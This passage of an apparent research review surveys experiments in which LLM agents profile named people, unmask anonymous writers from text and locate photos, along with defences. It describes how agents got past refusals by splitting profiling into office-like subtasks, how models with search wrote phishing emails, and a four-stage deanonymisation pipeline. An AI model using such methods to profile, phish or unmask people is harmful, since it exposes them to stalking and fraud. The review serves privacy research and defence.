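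An older result is less encouraging for an attacker. In another part of their study, Kim and colleagues gave the models only a person's email address and had them write a message tailored to that person. Sixty people judged the messages written for them. For the least successful type of message from a model with search, about 11 of the 27 non-academics said that nothing in it matched them. No more than 4 of the 33 academics said this about any type. The models dated from 2024 and read only search excerpts, so a current agent would presumably do better. The gap between the two groups probably remains, because it depends on how much other people have published about the members of each group.

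### Testing inferences on the people concerned

Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, asked the subjects themselves to check what was inferred about them, because an outsider can check whether someone wrote a paper but not whether the person is cautious about privacy. They recruited 14 cybersecurity professionals from their own network, all with active public profiles on LinkedIn and Facebook. A program collected the profiles, and OpenAI models, including GPT-5, turned them into a structured report on each person. Each report took about eight and a half minutes and cost about $0.16.

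The participants confirmed 97.9 percent of the extracted facts and noticed few omissions, which gave a recall of 96.6 percent. Older software for spotting names, places and dates found 73 percent of the same items, but about nine in ten of its results were wrong. The models did worst on the fullest profile, which accounted for 20 of the 25 missed items.

Participants also rated the models' inferences about such things as their interests, tone and career direction, giving an average of 4.73 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since people readily accept general descriptions of themselves.

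The same study included a harder test, in which agreeing with the model was no help. The system wrote twelve questions for each participant with four options apiece, such as possible reasons for a recruiter to get in touch, and predicted how the participant would rank them. Four options make six pairs. Kendall's τ measures the match between two rankings as

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

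so it is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random guesses. The mean was 0.36, which works out at about 4.1 pairs in the right order where chance would give 3. The system picked the participant's first choice 52 percent of the time, twice the chance rate. The profiles clearly contain some real information about people's preferences, but much less than a rating of 4.73 suggests.

### Facts and security answers

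Most of what the profiling agent collected would not help anyone answer a security question. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the largest groups of facts were accomplishments, such as publications and awards, and links to the person's own pages. A researcher's thirty papers can count as thirty facts. People who rated the sensitivity of each category gave accomplishments 3.1 out of 7, near the bottom. They rated health and finances highest, at 7.0, and the agent found almost nothing about either.

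None of the study's 17 categories is specifically for birthplace or date of birth, and a single category covers family members, friends and professional contacts. The table lists some common security answers with the closest category and the Gemini-based agent's accuracy in it.

| Security answer | Closest category | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's maiden name | Relationships, including family and professional contacts | 98% |
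| Date of birth | Core identity, including name, sex and age | 59% |
| First school | Affiliations, including employers and schools | 93% |
| Previous address | Location, including past addresses | 83% |
| Favourite food | Lifestyle and interests | 100% |
| City of birth | None | – |

These percentages measure the accuracy of the facts the agent reported, not the share of people for whom it found the answer. The relationships it reported, 98 percent of which were correct, could be almost entirely co-authors. Its 59 percent accuracy on core identity is surprisingly low compared with 93 percent overall, which shows that many easy facts can raise the overall figure even when results on the important ones are poor.

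An agent can collect more facts about people and still be worse at answering their security questions. The earlier formula for a targeted attack, f·q + (1 − f)·λ₃, shows this with invented numbers. Suppose one agent collects 96 facts about each person but finds a mother's maiden name for only 2 people in 100, and 93 percent of the names it finds are right. For everyone else the attacker tries three common surnames, which work about 2 percent of the time. The attack succeeds 0.02 × 0.93 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 4 percent, of the time. Another agent finds only maiden names, but finds them for 40 people in 100 with the same accuracy. The attack then succeeds 0.40 × 0.93 + 0.60 × 0.02, or about 38 percent, of the time, which is about ten times as often as with the first agent.

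Casoria and Romano included place and date of birth but reported them together with name, photograph and place of residence. Across the 14 participants, the models got 44 of these identity items right and 4 wrong. If all 28 names and photographs were correct, the models got 16 of a possible 42 answers right for the other three fields. The participants noticed no omissions among the identity items, so the missing answers probably weren't on the profiles. This fits Rabkin's finding that whether a stranger can look up an answer varies a lot between questions.

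Chen and colleagues tested the usefulness of their agent's profiles by writing job suggestions, product suggestions and headlines for each volunteer. The volunteers preferred the versions based on the agent's profile 70 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the task and the alternative. This is evidence about persuasion, and it doesn't show whether the profiles would work for account recovery. None of the experiments described here had an agent answer security questions about named strangers and then checked the answers with those people.

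### Ability, cost and speed

There is little evidence of a gain in ability, meaning that an agent finds things a competent person could not. The analyst with unlimited time beat the agent on both accuracy and coverage, and the PhD students cited as many pages as the agent did. The most likely exceptions are aggregated facts, such as the commute pieced together from café visits, because few people would read a stranger's whole posting history to look for patterns, though a determined stalker might.

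The evidence on cost and speed is much better. At $20 an hour, 18 minutes of a student's time costs about $6, so a $3 run on Gemini saves little money on one target, but it runs unattended. For a thousand targets, the students would need 304 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. A hundred copies of the agent would finish in about three and a half hours for at most $3,000. If the attacker already has the right profiles and only needs them read, the price reported by Casoria and Romano would reduce the cost to about $160.

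Unskilled attackers may gain the most from these agents, but the studies can't show this because they compared the agents only with PhD students and an analyst. A weaker baseline, such as someone who gives up after the first page of search results, would probably better represent many abusive ex-partners and bored teenagers.

These experiments used models released between 2023 and early 2026. Newer models should misread fewer pages and mix up people with the same name less often, so the error rates are probably already out of date, though even a better model can't find a maiden name that appears nowhere online.

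### Refusals

Chen and colleagues also recorded how often the models declined to profile someone. When the models relied on memory alone, GPT-4o declined in 10 percent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao in 70 percent, and Qwen3 Coder in 97 percent. DeepSeek never declined. When the models could search and answered as ordinary chatbots, they all complied every time.

The researchers ran the memory tests through the developers' programming interfaces and the search tests through their consumer websites, so the results don't establish that search switches off a safeguard. A model working from memory may also decline because it has no information about an obscure researcher. The models that did answer from memory got almost nothing right.

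Kim and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from a different request, to write an email asking the target for login details or money. Without web access, every model they tested refused. With search, GPT-4o and Claude wrote the emails in most settings tested, while Gemini kept refusing. Gemini also refused to collect contact details, with or without web tools.

Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 profiling requests in Google's Deep Research, which runs long searches on a user's behalf, but refused in only 3 percent of the custom agent's runs. Deep Research receives the whole request at once, whereas the agent breaks it into small tasks that look like ordinary office work, such as scoring an excerpt or condensing a page. GPT-4o still refused in 30 percent of the agent's runs. In early 2026, Lin and colleagues found that Claude and ChatGPT's research mode often refused to compile a profile, though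 they gave no rates. Their own agent compiled one anyway.

### Defences

As one defence, Chen and colleagues gave the model a standing instruction not to help profile private individuals. They tested it separately on four of the agent's tasks: scoring search results, condensing pages, updating the profile and drawing conclusions. It blocked only 7 percent of the conclusions on GPT-4o and nothing else. The researchers blame the procedural wording of the tasks. The instruction may also have been a poor fit, since it listed sensitive matters such as health, beliefs and daily routines, and summarising a page about someone's publications arguably doesn't conflict with that.

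People can also try to protect their own pages. Liu and colleagues proposed adding text that human visitors can't see but that misleads a model reading the page. In their tests, this protected email addresses better than the usual tricks, such as writing "AT" for the @ sign, and attempts to get round it had limited success. But when Chen and colleagues used the same method against their agent, it worked in at most 0.23 percent of cases, so hidden text isn't a reliable defence now. The results may differ because the model in the first study read one page and answered, while the agent processes each page in several steps and ran on newer models that may be better at ignoring stray instructions.

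The organisations that publish the information could remove hidden data from files, stop linking people's accounts automatically, and use initials in award announcements. Of 49 images that the agent collected in one set of runs, 7 still contained hidden data such as the camera model and, in some cases, the location. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much these changes would help. They used the agent's reports to help some volunteers send erasure requests, and the publishers and platforms took down the original posts and the copies. To make those requests, the volunteers had to know which pages the agent had used.

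## Experiments in which AI agents name an anonymous writer

Re-identification uses facts that an anonymous writer gave away in posts or an interview to find the writer's name. It is the reverse of profiling, in which an agent starts with a name and collects facts. Researchers usually treat re-identification as a matching problem in which the attacker compares an anonymous text with a set of candidates and either picks one or abstains. The set may be a file of 89,000 accounts or everyone with a page on the web.

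Precision matters more than recall when an agent names an anonymous writer, because a wrong guess can direct angry phone calls to someone who didn't write the text, whereas a wrong guess at a security question only uses up an attempt. In an invented example, someone tries to identify 1,000 anonymous critics of a company. An agent with 60 percent recall and 60 percent precision names 600 critics and 400 bystanders, while an agent with 30 percent recall and 99 percent precision names 300 critics and 3 bystanders. Low precision doesn't make an agent harmless, because some attackers won't care about the bystanders.

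### Interviews with scientists

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews that an AI model had conducted about how people use AI at work. The company had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the 125 scientists among the participants. They were fairly easy to target because the interviewer began by asking about a recent research project, and research projects tend to lead to publications that name the researchers.

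A model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work. For each one, an agent searched the web for publications that fitted the description and rated its confidence in every candidate. In seven interviews, it rated its confidence in a match "very high". Li compared the publications with the transcripts by hand and accepted six of the seven. The seventh interview was probably about a project still under review, though the agent had found earlier papers by much the same group.

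The six matches amount to 25 percent of the subset of 24 scientists, but under 5 percent of all 125. Each match identified a publication, which points to one person if it is a dissertation but leaves five candidates if it is a paper with five authors. Nobody could confirm the matches because the participants' names aren't public. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li reported that existing safeguards could be circumvented but withheld the details.

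Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down. The company replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the wording about consent on the dataset's page, but as of 8 January 2026 it had done nothing else.

### Hacker News users

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose names could be checked because they had linked to their own LinkedIn page in their public bio. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles, personal web addresses and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user.

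The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 percent recall), named 25 wrongly (90 percent precision) and abstained on the rest. At $1 to $4 per profile, each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a person hours, and they attribute the threat to lower cost, not to any ability that a skilled investigator lacks. That seems plausible, but the hours are an estimate, not a measurement. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) later compared an agent with professional investigators and found that it matched them at one-eighteenth of the cost, but the people being profiled were already known by name.

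The agent did worse on Reddit. It named 13 of 25 academics and gave five wrong names. Among 36 people who had posted about software careers, it named 9 and gave one wrong name. Many of the career posts discussed the job in general terms, without mentioning an employer or project that would distinguish the writer.

Lermen and colleagues also had their agent try to identify 33 of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, and judged nine of its names right and two wrong. Nine of 33 is 27 percent, close to Li's 25 percent, so the result is hardly evidence of a better agent. They describe it as 50 percent more matches than Li found, but they also attempted more interviews.

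Everyone in the Hacker News test had chosen to link their posts to their real identity, so they had little reason to watch what they wrote, and deleting the link afterwards didn't make their old comments more careful. A whistleblower would probably leave out the employer and the city. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect lower recall on ordinary pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to those accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker would abstain on a cautious writer rather than guess wrongly more often.

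Even if they are right about that, the agent's precision won't be the same for more careful writers. The agent gave a wrong name for about 7 percent of the 338 users. If it named only 10 percent of more careful writers correctly and still misnamed 7 percent, its precision would drop below 60 percent.

### Four stages

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study because nobody can tell how much the search engine contributed. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack on a fixed set of candidates. They also reversed the direction of the search, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A stalker who knows a victim's name might do the same to read what the victim writes under a pseudonym.

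The attack has four stages:

- **Extract.** A model reads a user's posts and reduces them to a short biography.
- **Search.** Software turns each biography into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the 100 accounts closest to the target.
- **Reason.** A cheap model reads the 100 and picks one or none, and a stronger model then compares that pick with the target in detail.
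- **Calibrate.** The attacker keeps only the matches in which the model states enough confidence. A stricter threshold gives fewer names and fewer mistakes.

For comparison, the researchers adapted a 2008 attack in which Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. The adapted version compares lists of attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gives rare ones more weight. The table shows the share of the 987 people that each method found.

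| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted 2008 attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 percent precision, the full attack finds about 445 people and gets four or five wrong. Most of the gain comes from the reasoning stage. The closest embedding often belongs to someone else with a similar career, and a model that reads both biographies can find the detail that rules that person out. Extra reasoning effort helps only at the strictest threshold, where the attacker needs to be nearly certain.

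The jump from 0.1 to 45.1 percent makes the older method look worse than it is, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed it for tables of film ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested both methods on the Netflix data with very little information. The older method still identified 56.0 percent of the people, compared with 79.2 percent for AI agents. Models therefore improve on the older method where it already worked, but their ability to use ordinary prose is a much larger change. Griffith and Jakobsson needed tables the state had already made, whereas a language model can make its own table from a few years of someone's comments.

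People who have written more are also much easier to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users between a general film forum and several specialised ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90 percent precision, they found 3.1 percent of the people who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had discussed ten or more.

### More candidates, and targets with no match

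Adding candidates made the Hacker News attack less successful, but only slowly. At 90 percent precision, recall was 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates, 63.2 percent with 10,000 and 55.2 percent with all 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these and smaller sets:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 · log₁₀ N

Here N is the number of candidates, so the percentage falls by about nine points with each tenfold increase. The line gives 45 percent for a million candidates and 27 percent for 100 million, although 100 million is more than a thousand times the size of the largest set tested.

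Accuracy also depends on who the other candidates are. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes a test in which two older open-weight models picked a paper's author from five names, given the title and abstract. The models were less decisive and less accurate when all five people worked on closely related topics than when the four wrong ones came from unrelated fields. Even one other candidate in the author's specialism probably makes identification harder than a large number from unrelated fields.

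In the Hacker News test, every target had a match somewhere in the set. A real attacker often can't know that, since the author of an anonymous post may not have a LinkedIn page at all. If π is the share of targets who do have a match, then

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where T is the recall, M is the share of matchable targets who get a wrong name, and F is the share of unmatchable targets who get any name. Take an attack with T at 50 percent, M at 2 percent and F at 1 percent (my numbers are invented, though not unrealistic). If everyone has a match, precision is 96 percent. If one target in ten does, it is 82 percent, and if one in a hundred does, it falls to 33 percent. The attack is no worse than before, but two of every three names now belong to bystanders.

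Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later half and tested whether an attack could match the two. For 5,000 users, the second half was missing, so any match was false. They calculated that the attack would still reach 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. For that to be true, the attack could falsely match at most about one in a million users who have no match. A sample of 5,000 is too small to measure such a low rate, so the attack must have made no false matches among them at that threshold. A true rate of 1 in 5,000 could easily produce the same result, and the precision would then be about 4 percent.

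### Search and memory

A model may name someone because it found the right page or because it remembers the person from training. To separate the two, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used invented interviews with people whose identities they knew. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A model collected facts from those pages and wrote an interview with each person in the style of Anthropic's real interviews, leaving out direct identifiers. Thirty people who tried to tell real interviews from invented ones were right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than chance.

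Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model set to a particular reasoning effort, with or without search. Those with search could make up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers blocked results from r/IAmA. The best five configurations named 47.0 to 48.3 percent of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The scoring was generous, because a model could offer several names and got credit if any was right.

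Without search, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) named between 15 and 28 percent of the interviewees, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8 percent. Search added at least 19 percentage points for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Even with search, these two often typed the person's name into a query before any page had mentioned it, so they were checking a guess from memory. When Wen and Li reran those interviews without search, the models still got about 80 percent right. In interviews where the name had first appeared in the search results, Kimi K3 got only 25 percent right without search, and GLM-5.3 Flash got 18 percent.

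The hardest step was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the models gave the correct answer 91 percent of the time, but even the best configuration brought up the name for only 53 percent of the people. Searching for longer didn't seem to help much, since the five best configurations had almost the same accuracy but took anywhere from 41 to 258 seconds per interview.

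Newer models can often name an anonymous writer from memory alone. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. Given a list of 3,672 reviewers, the model improved from 55 to 76 percent accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews.

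This worked only for writers already familiar to the model. Fable 5.2 named the author of 76 percent of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none of those by people it rated as unfamiliar. It also gave the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and 69 percent of those by users with more than 500 posts in the forum over the past year. A username still has to be linked to a real name. The method poses little risk to a little-known anonymous writer, such as a small-town dentist, but people who have published a lot can't escape it by deleting their old posts.

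### The confidence filter

Most of the names the models offered in the invented interviews were wrong. The six strongest configurations with search had a precision of between 18 and 45 percent, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash put forward 2,087 names for 822 people. When Wen and Li kept only the names the model had labelled as high or very high confidence, precision for the same six rose to between 89 and 97 percent. An attacker can apply the same filter at no extra cost, so the raw error rate protects bystanders less than it seems to.

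How well the filter works depends on the model, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97 percent of the time when it reported very high confidence, but only 44 percent when it reported high confidence. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reported higher confidence when it lost access to search, and the precision of its top confidence label fell from 99 to 55 percent. An attacker who has no known answers to test against won't know whether to trust the labels. When the correct name was in the search results but the model didn't choose it, the model named a specific wrong person 82 percent of the time.

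### Masking names and telling models not to look

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of the interviews, using 12 configurations. They chose only interviews that at least one configuration had already solved, so average accuracy starts at 75 percent rather than below 50.

| Defence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names masked by software | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% |
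| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |
| Original text, model told not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Many researchers mask the names of people, places and organisations before they publish data. After masking, 85 percent of the interviews were still vulnerable to at least one configuration. A job, a project and the years someone spent on it can identify a person without any names. False details worked better, but some models detected that they contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the interview inaccurate, which undermines the purpose of publishing it.

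The instruction not to identify anyone had very different effects across models. Accuracy fell from over 95 percent to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning effort. It barely changed for GPT-5 Mini at minimal effort, and it rose from 42.7 to 47.6 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

Models that withheld the name had often already found it. Of the 989 answers that named nobody, 37 percent came after a search that had returned the person's real name, and 58 percent still described the person, for example by occupation and institution. In one case the model made eight searches, two of them containing the real name, and then returned an empty list. A name in the search results doesn't prove that the model recognised whose it was, but models without the instruction nearly always made the connection. The instruction also affected the searches, reducing the share of runs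 that retrieved the name from 77 to 44 percent. These results are relevant to deciding where a refusal rule should apply, though someone running an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

### Why 48 percent becomes 3.4 percent

Wen and Li also ran an attack on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews. In the first pass, the agent gave a confident answer for 124. Sixty of those answers pointed to the published dataset and three to a business, which left 61 that named a person. A second try at the 60 interviews produced 11 more names. The researchers then ran each of these 72 interviews up to four times and accepted a name only if the same person came up at least three times. Forty-two passed, and a variant of the attack added one more, for a total of 43 (3.4 percent).

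So 30 of the 72 confident answers weren't reproduced when the task was repeated. The 43 that were may still include errors, because a model can make the same mistake four times and nobody has the true names. The agent may also have missed some identifiable people.

Most of the gap between 48 and 3.4 percent probably comes from how people were selected. The overall success rate is the share of people who have left a findable trail, multiplied by the success rate among those people. In Li's study, 24 of the 125 scientists mentioned published work and the agent identified a quarter of those, or 4.8 percent of all 125. For the invented interviews, Wen and Li selected people who had pages about themselves online and built the interviews from those pages, so nearly everyone had a trail. If an agent also identified 48 percent of the real participants who had a trail, an overall rate of 3.4 percent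 would mean that about 7 percent had one. This estimate is rough because the attack on the real interviews used a smaller model and a stricter test.

Occupation makes a large difference to how easily AI agents can identify someone. In the invented interviews, the configurations confidently and correctly named 51 percent of the professors on average, but only 6 percent of the actors. A professor's papers and employer appear together in public indexes, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast. In the real interviews, the rate was also higher for scientists than for other workers, and there were only three confirmed matches among 125 people in creative jobs.

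How useful a 3.4 percent success rate is depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to unmask a particular participant has about one chance in thirty, and less if that person has published nothing. A blackmailer willing to target anyone can run all the interviews and keep the confident answers. At Li's price of under 50 cents an attempt, running the whole set once would cost at most $625, or less than $15 for each of the 43 people.

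### Rewriting as a defence

If masking names isn't enough, a publisher can have a model rewrite the details that give people away. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) describe AURA, a system they built for this. They tested it on 53 real interviews from Anthropic that an agent had linked to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors.

AURA first uses a model with web search to list the details that could identify the speaker. Another model rewrites the interview repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. The system compares the result with the original to find the risky passages, restores the rest of the original text, and generates several replacements for each gap. It chooses the version that leaks the least, and breaks ties by choosing the one that loses the least information.

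To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about each speaker with things the speaker had reported. An invented example would pair being a nurse with not trusting AI with patient notes. They made 4,758 pairs and had a model judge how many a reader could still recover. The table gives the range across three attacking models.

| Method | People re-identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
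| Names masked by software | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier AI anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, details chosen for each speaker | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA loses about a quarter of the information. It keeps over 96 percent of the statements about AI use, so most of the loss concerns who the speakers are. That is a small problem for a researcher studying what people complain about, but a serious one for someone comparing nurses with lawyers. The detailed instructions protected privacy less well than the short ones, perhaps because they also specified what to preserve.

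Random word replacement has a mathematical privacy guarantee, but at the strictest setting it made the text unusable. AURA has no such guarantee. Li and colleagues showed only that it resists three models on 53 interviews. A better model might defeat it later, and a publisher can't withdraw copies that are already out.

Rewriting also protects individual writers a little. Desai and colleagues had a model paraphrase texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. Accuracy at identifying the author fell from about 41 to 15 percent for a set of private peer reviews. For Reddit comments, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 16.8 to 10.4 percent, because the content still identified many of the writers.

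## Experiments on locating and recognising people from photographs

A photograph can reveal where it was taken and who is in it. Working out the location is mostly a matter of knowledge and reasoning, like naming an anonymous writer from text. A model can do it from general knowledge, such as what American road markings look like, even if nobody has ever posted a picture of that street. Recognising a stranger mostly requires the right database, because a face contains no comparable clues to a name and someone has to find another picture of it with a name beside it.

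### How a model locates a photo

Phones usually store GPS coordinates in the photo file, but the picture itself can reveal where it was taken even after they are deleted. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo of a modern shopping street with flats above the shops and signs for three retailers. A model concluded from the buildings and road markings that this was an upscale American suburb. It then matched the three retailers to a single development in Austin, Texas, and named an apartment building as the photographer's position.

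General features of a scene narrow down the region, and small details identify the street. Gemini 3 Flash used signs in 69 percent of the cases where it placed a photo within 1 km of the right spot. When it could place a photo only roughly, it relied mainly on the type of landscape, the plants and the climate.

Web search helps most with finding the specific place once the region is known. GPT-5-mini placed 7.6 percent of the photos within 1 km without search and 11.0 percent with it, but search slightly reduced the share within 25 km, from 39.2 to 37.5 percent. The model could probably recognise Texas, for example, from its training and needed search only to find a particular group of shops. Shi and colleagues raised the 1 km figure to 17.0 percent by having the model list the clues first and then narrow the location down from country to street.

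### The California test

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photos with iPhones in six Californian areas and used the GPS data to score the models' guesses. They sorted most of the photos into three levels of sensitivity:

- **Level 1, low risk:** an identifiable person away from home. The location shows where that person was at one moment.
- **Level 2, medium risk:** a home or the area right beside it, with no identifiable person. The location stays useful for as long as the household lives there.
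- **Level 3, high risk:** an identifiable person at home.

Another 46 photos showed the surroundings mainly in reflections, for example on a car's bodywork. The idea came from a Japanese case in which a stalker used the reflections in a singer's eyes to work out where she lived.

The researchers tested 13 models and 268 people from a crowdsourcing site. The people could search the web but had little experience of locating photos. The table shows some of the results for a single guess. The last column uses a limit of 1,850 feet (564 metres), the radius within which California's privacy law treats a location as precise.

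| Guesser | Photos answered | Median error | Within 564 m, of all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 with reasoning | 16% | 3.4 km | 4.9% |

The median errors are misleading because they exclude outliers and any photos the model didn't answer. GPT-4o had the lowest median error, 0.4 km, but gave a usable answer for only one photo in eight. It was capable of answering more. When Luo and colleagues asked it to analyse the clues first, it answered 74 percent of the photos it had previously left unanswered.

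Gemini was about three times as likely as the crowdworkers to come within 564 metres of a photo's location. That probably overstates how much it helps an attacker, since people paid for small online tasks have little reason to spend an hour on one photo. Google Lens, a free image search tool that people already had, is a fairer comparison. It beat most of the language models in 500 such tests that the investigative group Bellingcat ran in June 2025, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini beat Google Lens. In mid-2025, an attacker could therefore do better than Google Lens only by choosing one of the few best models.

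The models were also less accurate on the more sensitive photos. The share of guesses within 564 metres was about 11 percentage points lower at Level 2 than at Level 1, and another 3 points lower at Level 3. A residential street usually has fewer signs than a shopping street, which may explain much of the drop.

Most of these figures come from models without tools. Luo and colleagues retested o3 with search and image zooming on some of the photos it had failed, and its median error fell from 64 to 27 km. Some of that improvement could be luck, because they retested only photos on which it had done badly. In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, o3 placed 34 percent of 50 street views from various American cities within 564 metres of the true location with tools and 16 percent without, a difference of only nine photos.

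### Results from 2026

Shi and colleagues used 525 outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly stated the location. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7 percent of them within 1 km of the true location and 58.5 percent within 25 km, for less than 20 cents a photo. Its median error was 9.2 km, but its mean error was 521 km because some guesses were on the wrong side of a continent or even farther away.

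In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 172 of the California photos, those from Level 1 and the reflections. With no defence, the best model at each task named the right city for 45 percent of the photos and the right street for 13 percent. They also tested three of the models on 600 street views from 60 cities worldwide. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 67 percent and the right street for 5 percent.

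These 2026 papers tested models released in 2024 and 2025, so current models can probably do at least as well.

Xu and colleagues also write that earlier attacks had a success rate of up to 99 percent and revealed home addresses. The 99 percent seems to be o3's rate for naming the right metropolitan area in the California test, counting only the photos for which it gave an answer. The model placed just 34 photos in the right census block, which is roughly a street.

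### What an error in kilometres means

The harm from a correct guess depends heavily on how close it is. The table shows how many people live within a given distance of a guess, assuming 3,000 residents per square kilometre, which is fairly dense for a suburb.

| Error | Area within that distance | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 1,960 km² | 5.9 million |
| 4.4 km (GPT-5's median in California) | 59 km² | 180,000 |
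| 1 km | 3.1 km² | 9,400 |
| 564 m | 1.0 km² | 3,000 |
| 20 m | 0.001 km² | 4 |

Knowing a person's city is of little use against most people, who don't hide it, but it can be very dangerous for someone who has moved away from a violent partner. It also helps an agent that already has a name to rule out people with the same name in other cities.

A guess within 1 km identifies a neighbourhood. Combined with a name, that may be enough to pick the right entry in an address directory. An attacker can also compare the photo with street imagery, which is practical for one square kilometre but not for 2,000. Attackers can therefore sometimes find a more precise location than the model's guess.

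The models rarely located a photo precisely enough for a stranger to find the person's house. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them at finding the neighbourhood, put 84 of the California photos in the right census tract and 32 in the right block, and a block contains many homes. Even an exact location may not be the person's home, but a café they visited once.

### Editing the clues

Hiding one clue in a photo gives little protection because the model uses the remaining clues. When Xu and colleagues covered the most revealing detail in each photo with a white patch, o3's accuracy at naming the city fell only from 29 to 25 percent.

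The GeoCloak system makes three edited versions of a photo. One removes the detail, one replaces it and one adds a misleading detail, such as a sign that belongs in another city. The system keeps the version that moves o3's guess the farthest. The researchers then tested the edited photos on seven models that had not been used to choose the edits.

| Model | City, before | City, after | Street, before | Street, after |
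|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (used to choose the edits) | 28.6% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | 32.2% | 9.5% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.1% | 5.3% | 10.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% | 2.9% | 12.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.6% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.6% | 1.2% | 7.1% | 0% |

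City accuracy fell by 67 percent for o3 and by 71 to 91 percent for the other seven models, so the protection wasn't specific to the model that chose the edits. The street figures are less certain, since 3 percent of 172 photos is only about five. Adding a misleading detail reduced accuracy more than removing a detail did. o3's city accuracy was 13 percent using only the versions with an added detail and 22 percent using only those with a detail removed. False details also protected the anonymous interviews better than masking did.

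Shi and colleagues built a similar defence that edits about three details in a photo to suggest a similar-looking place elsewhere. It cut Gemini 3 Flash's share of guesses within 1 km from 25.7 to 3.8 percent. They also tested it against attackers who expect such edits and ask for several possible locations or ignore conflicting clues. The defence was somewhat less effective but still prevented most precise guesses. Xu and colleagues leave such tests for later work.

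These edits make the photo partly false. In a study of 20 people, participants judged 85 percent of GeoCloak's pictures natural, compared with 98 percent of the originals. An edited picture is good enough for a holiday photo, but a journalist or someone selling a house couldn't use it. A convincing false clue might also send a stalker to someone else's neighbourhood. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) argues instead for invisible changes to the pixels. The pixel-level method that Xu and colleagues tested protected locations about as well as GeoCloak, but participants judged only 2 percent of its pictures natural.

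### Faces and the index behind them

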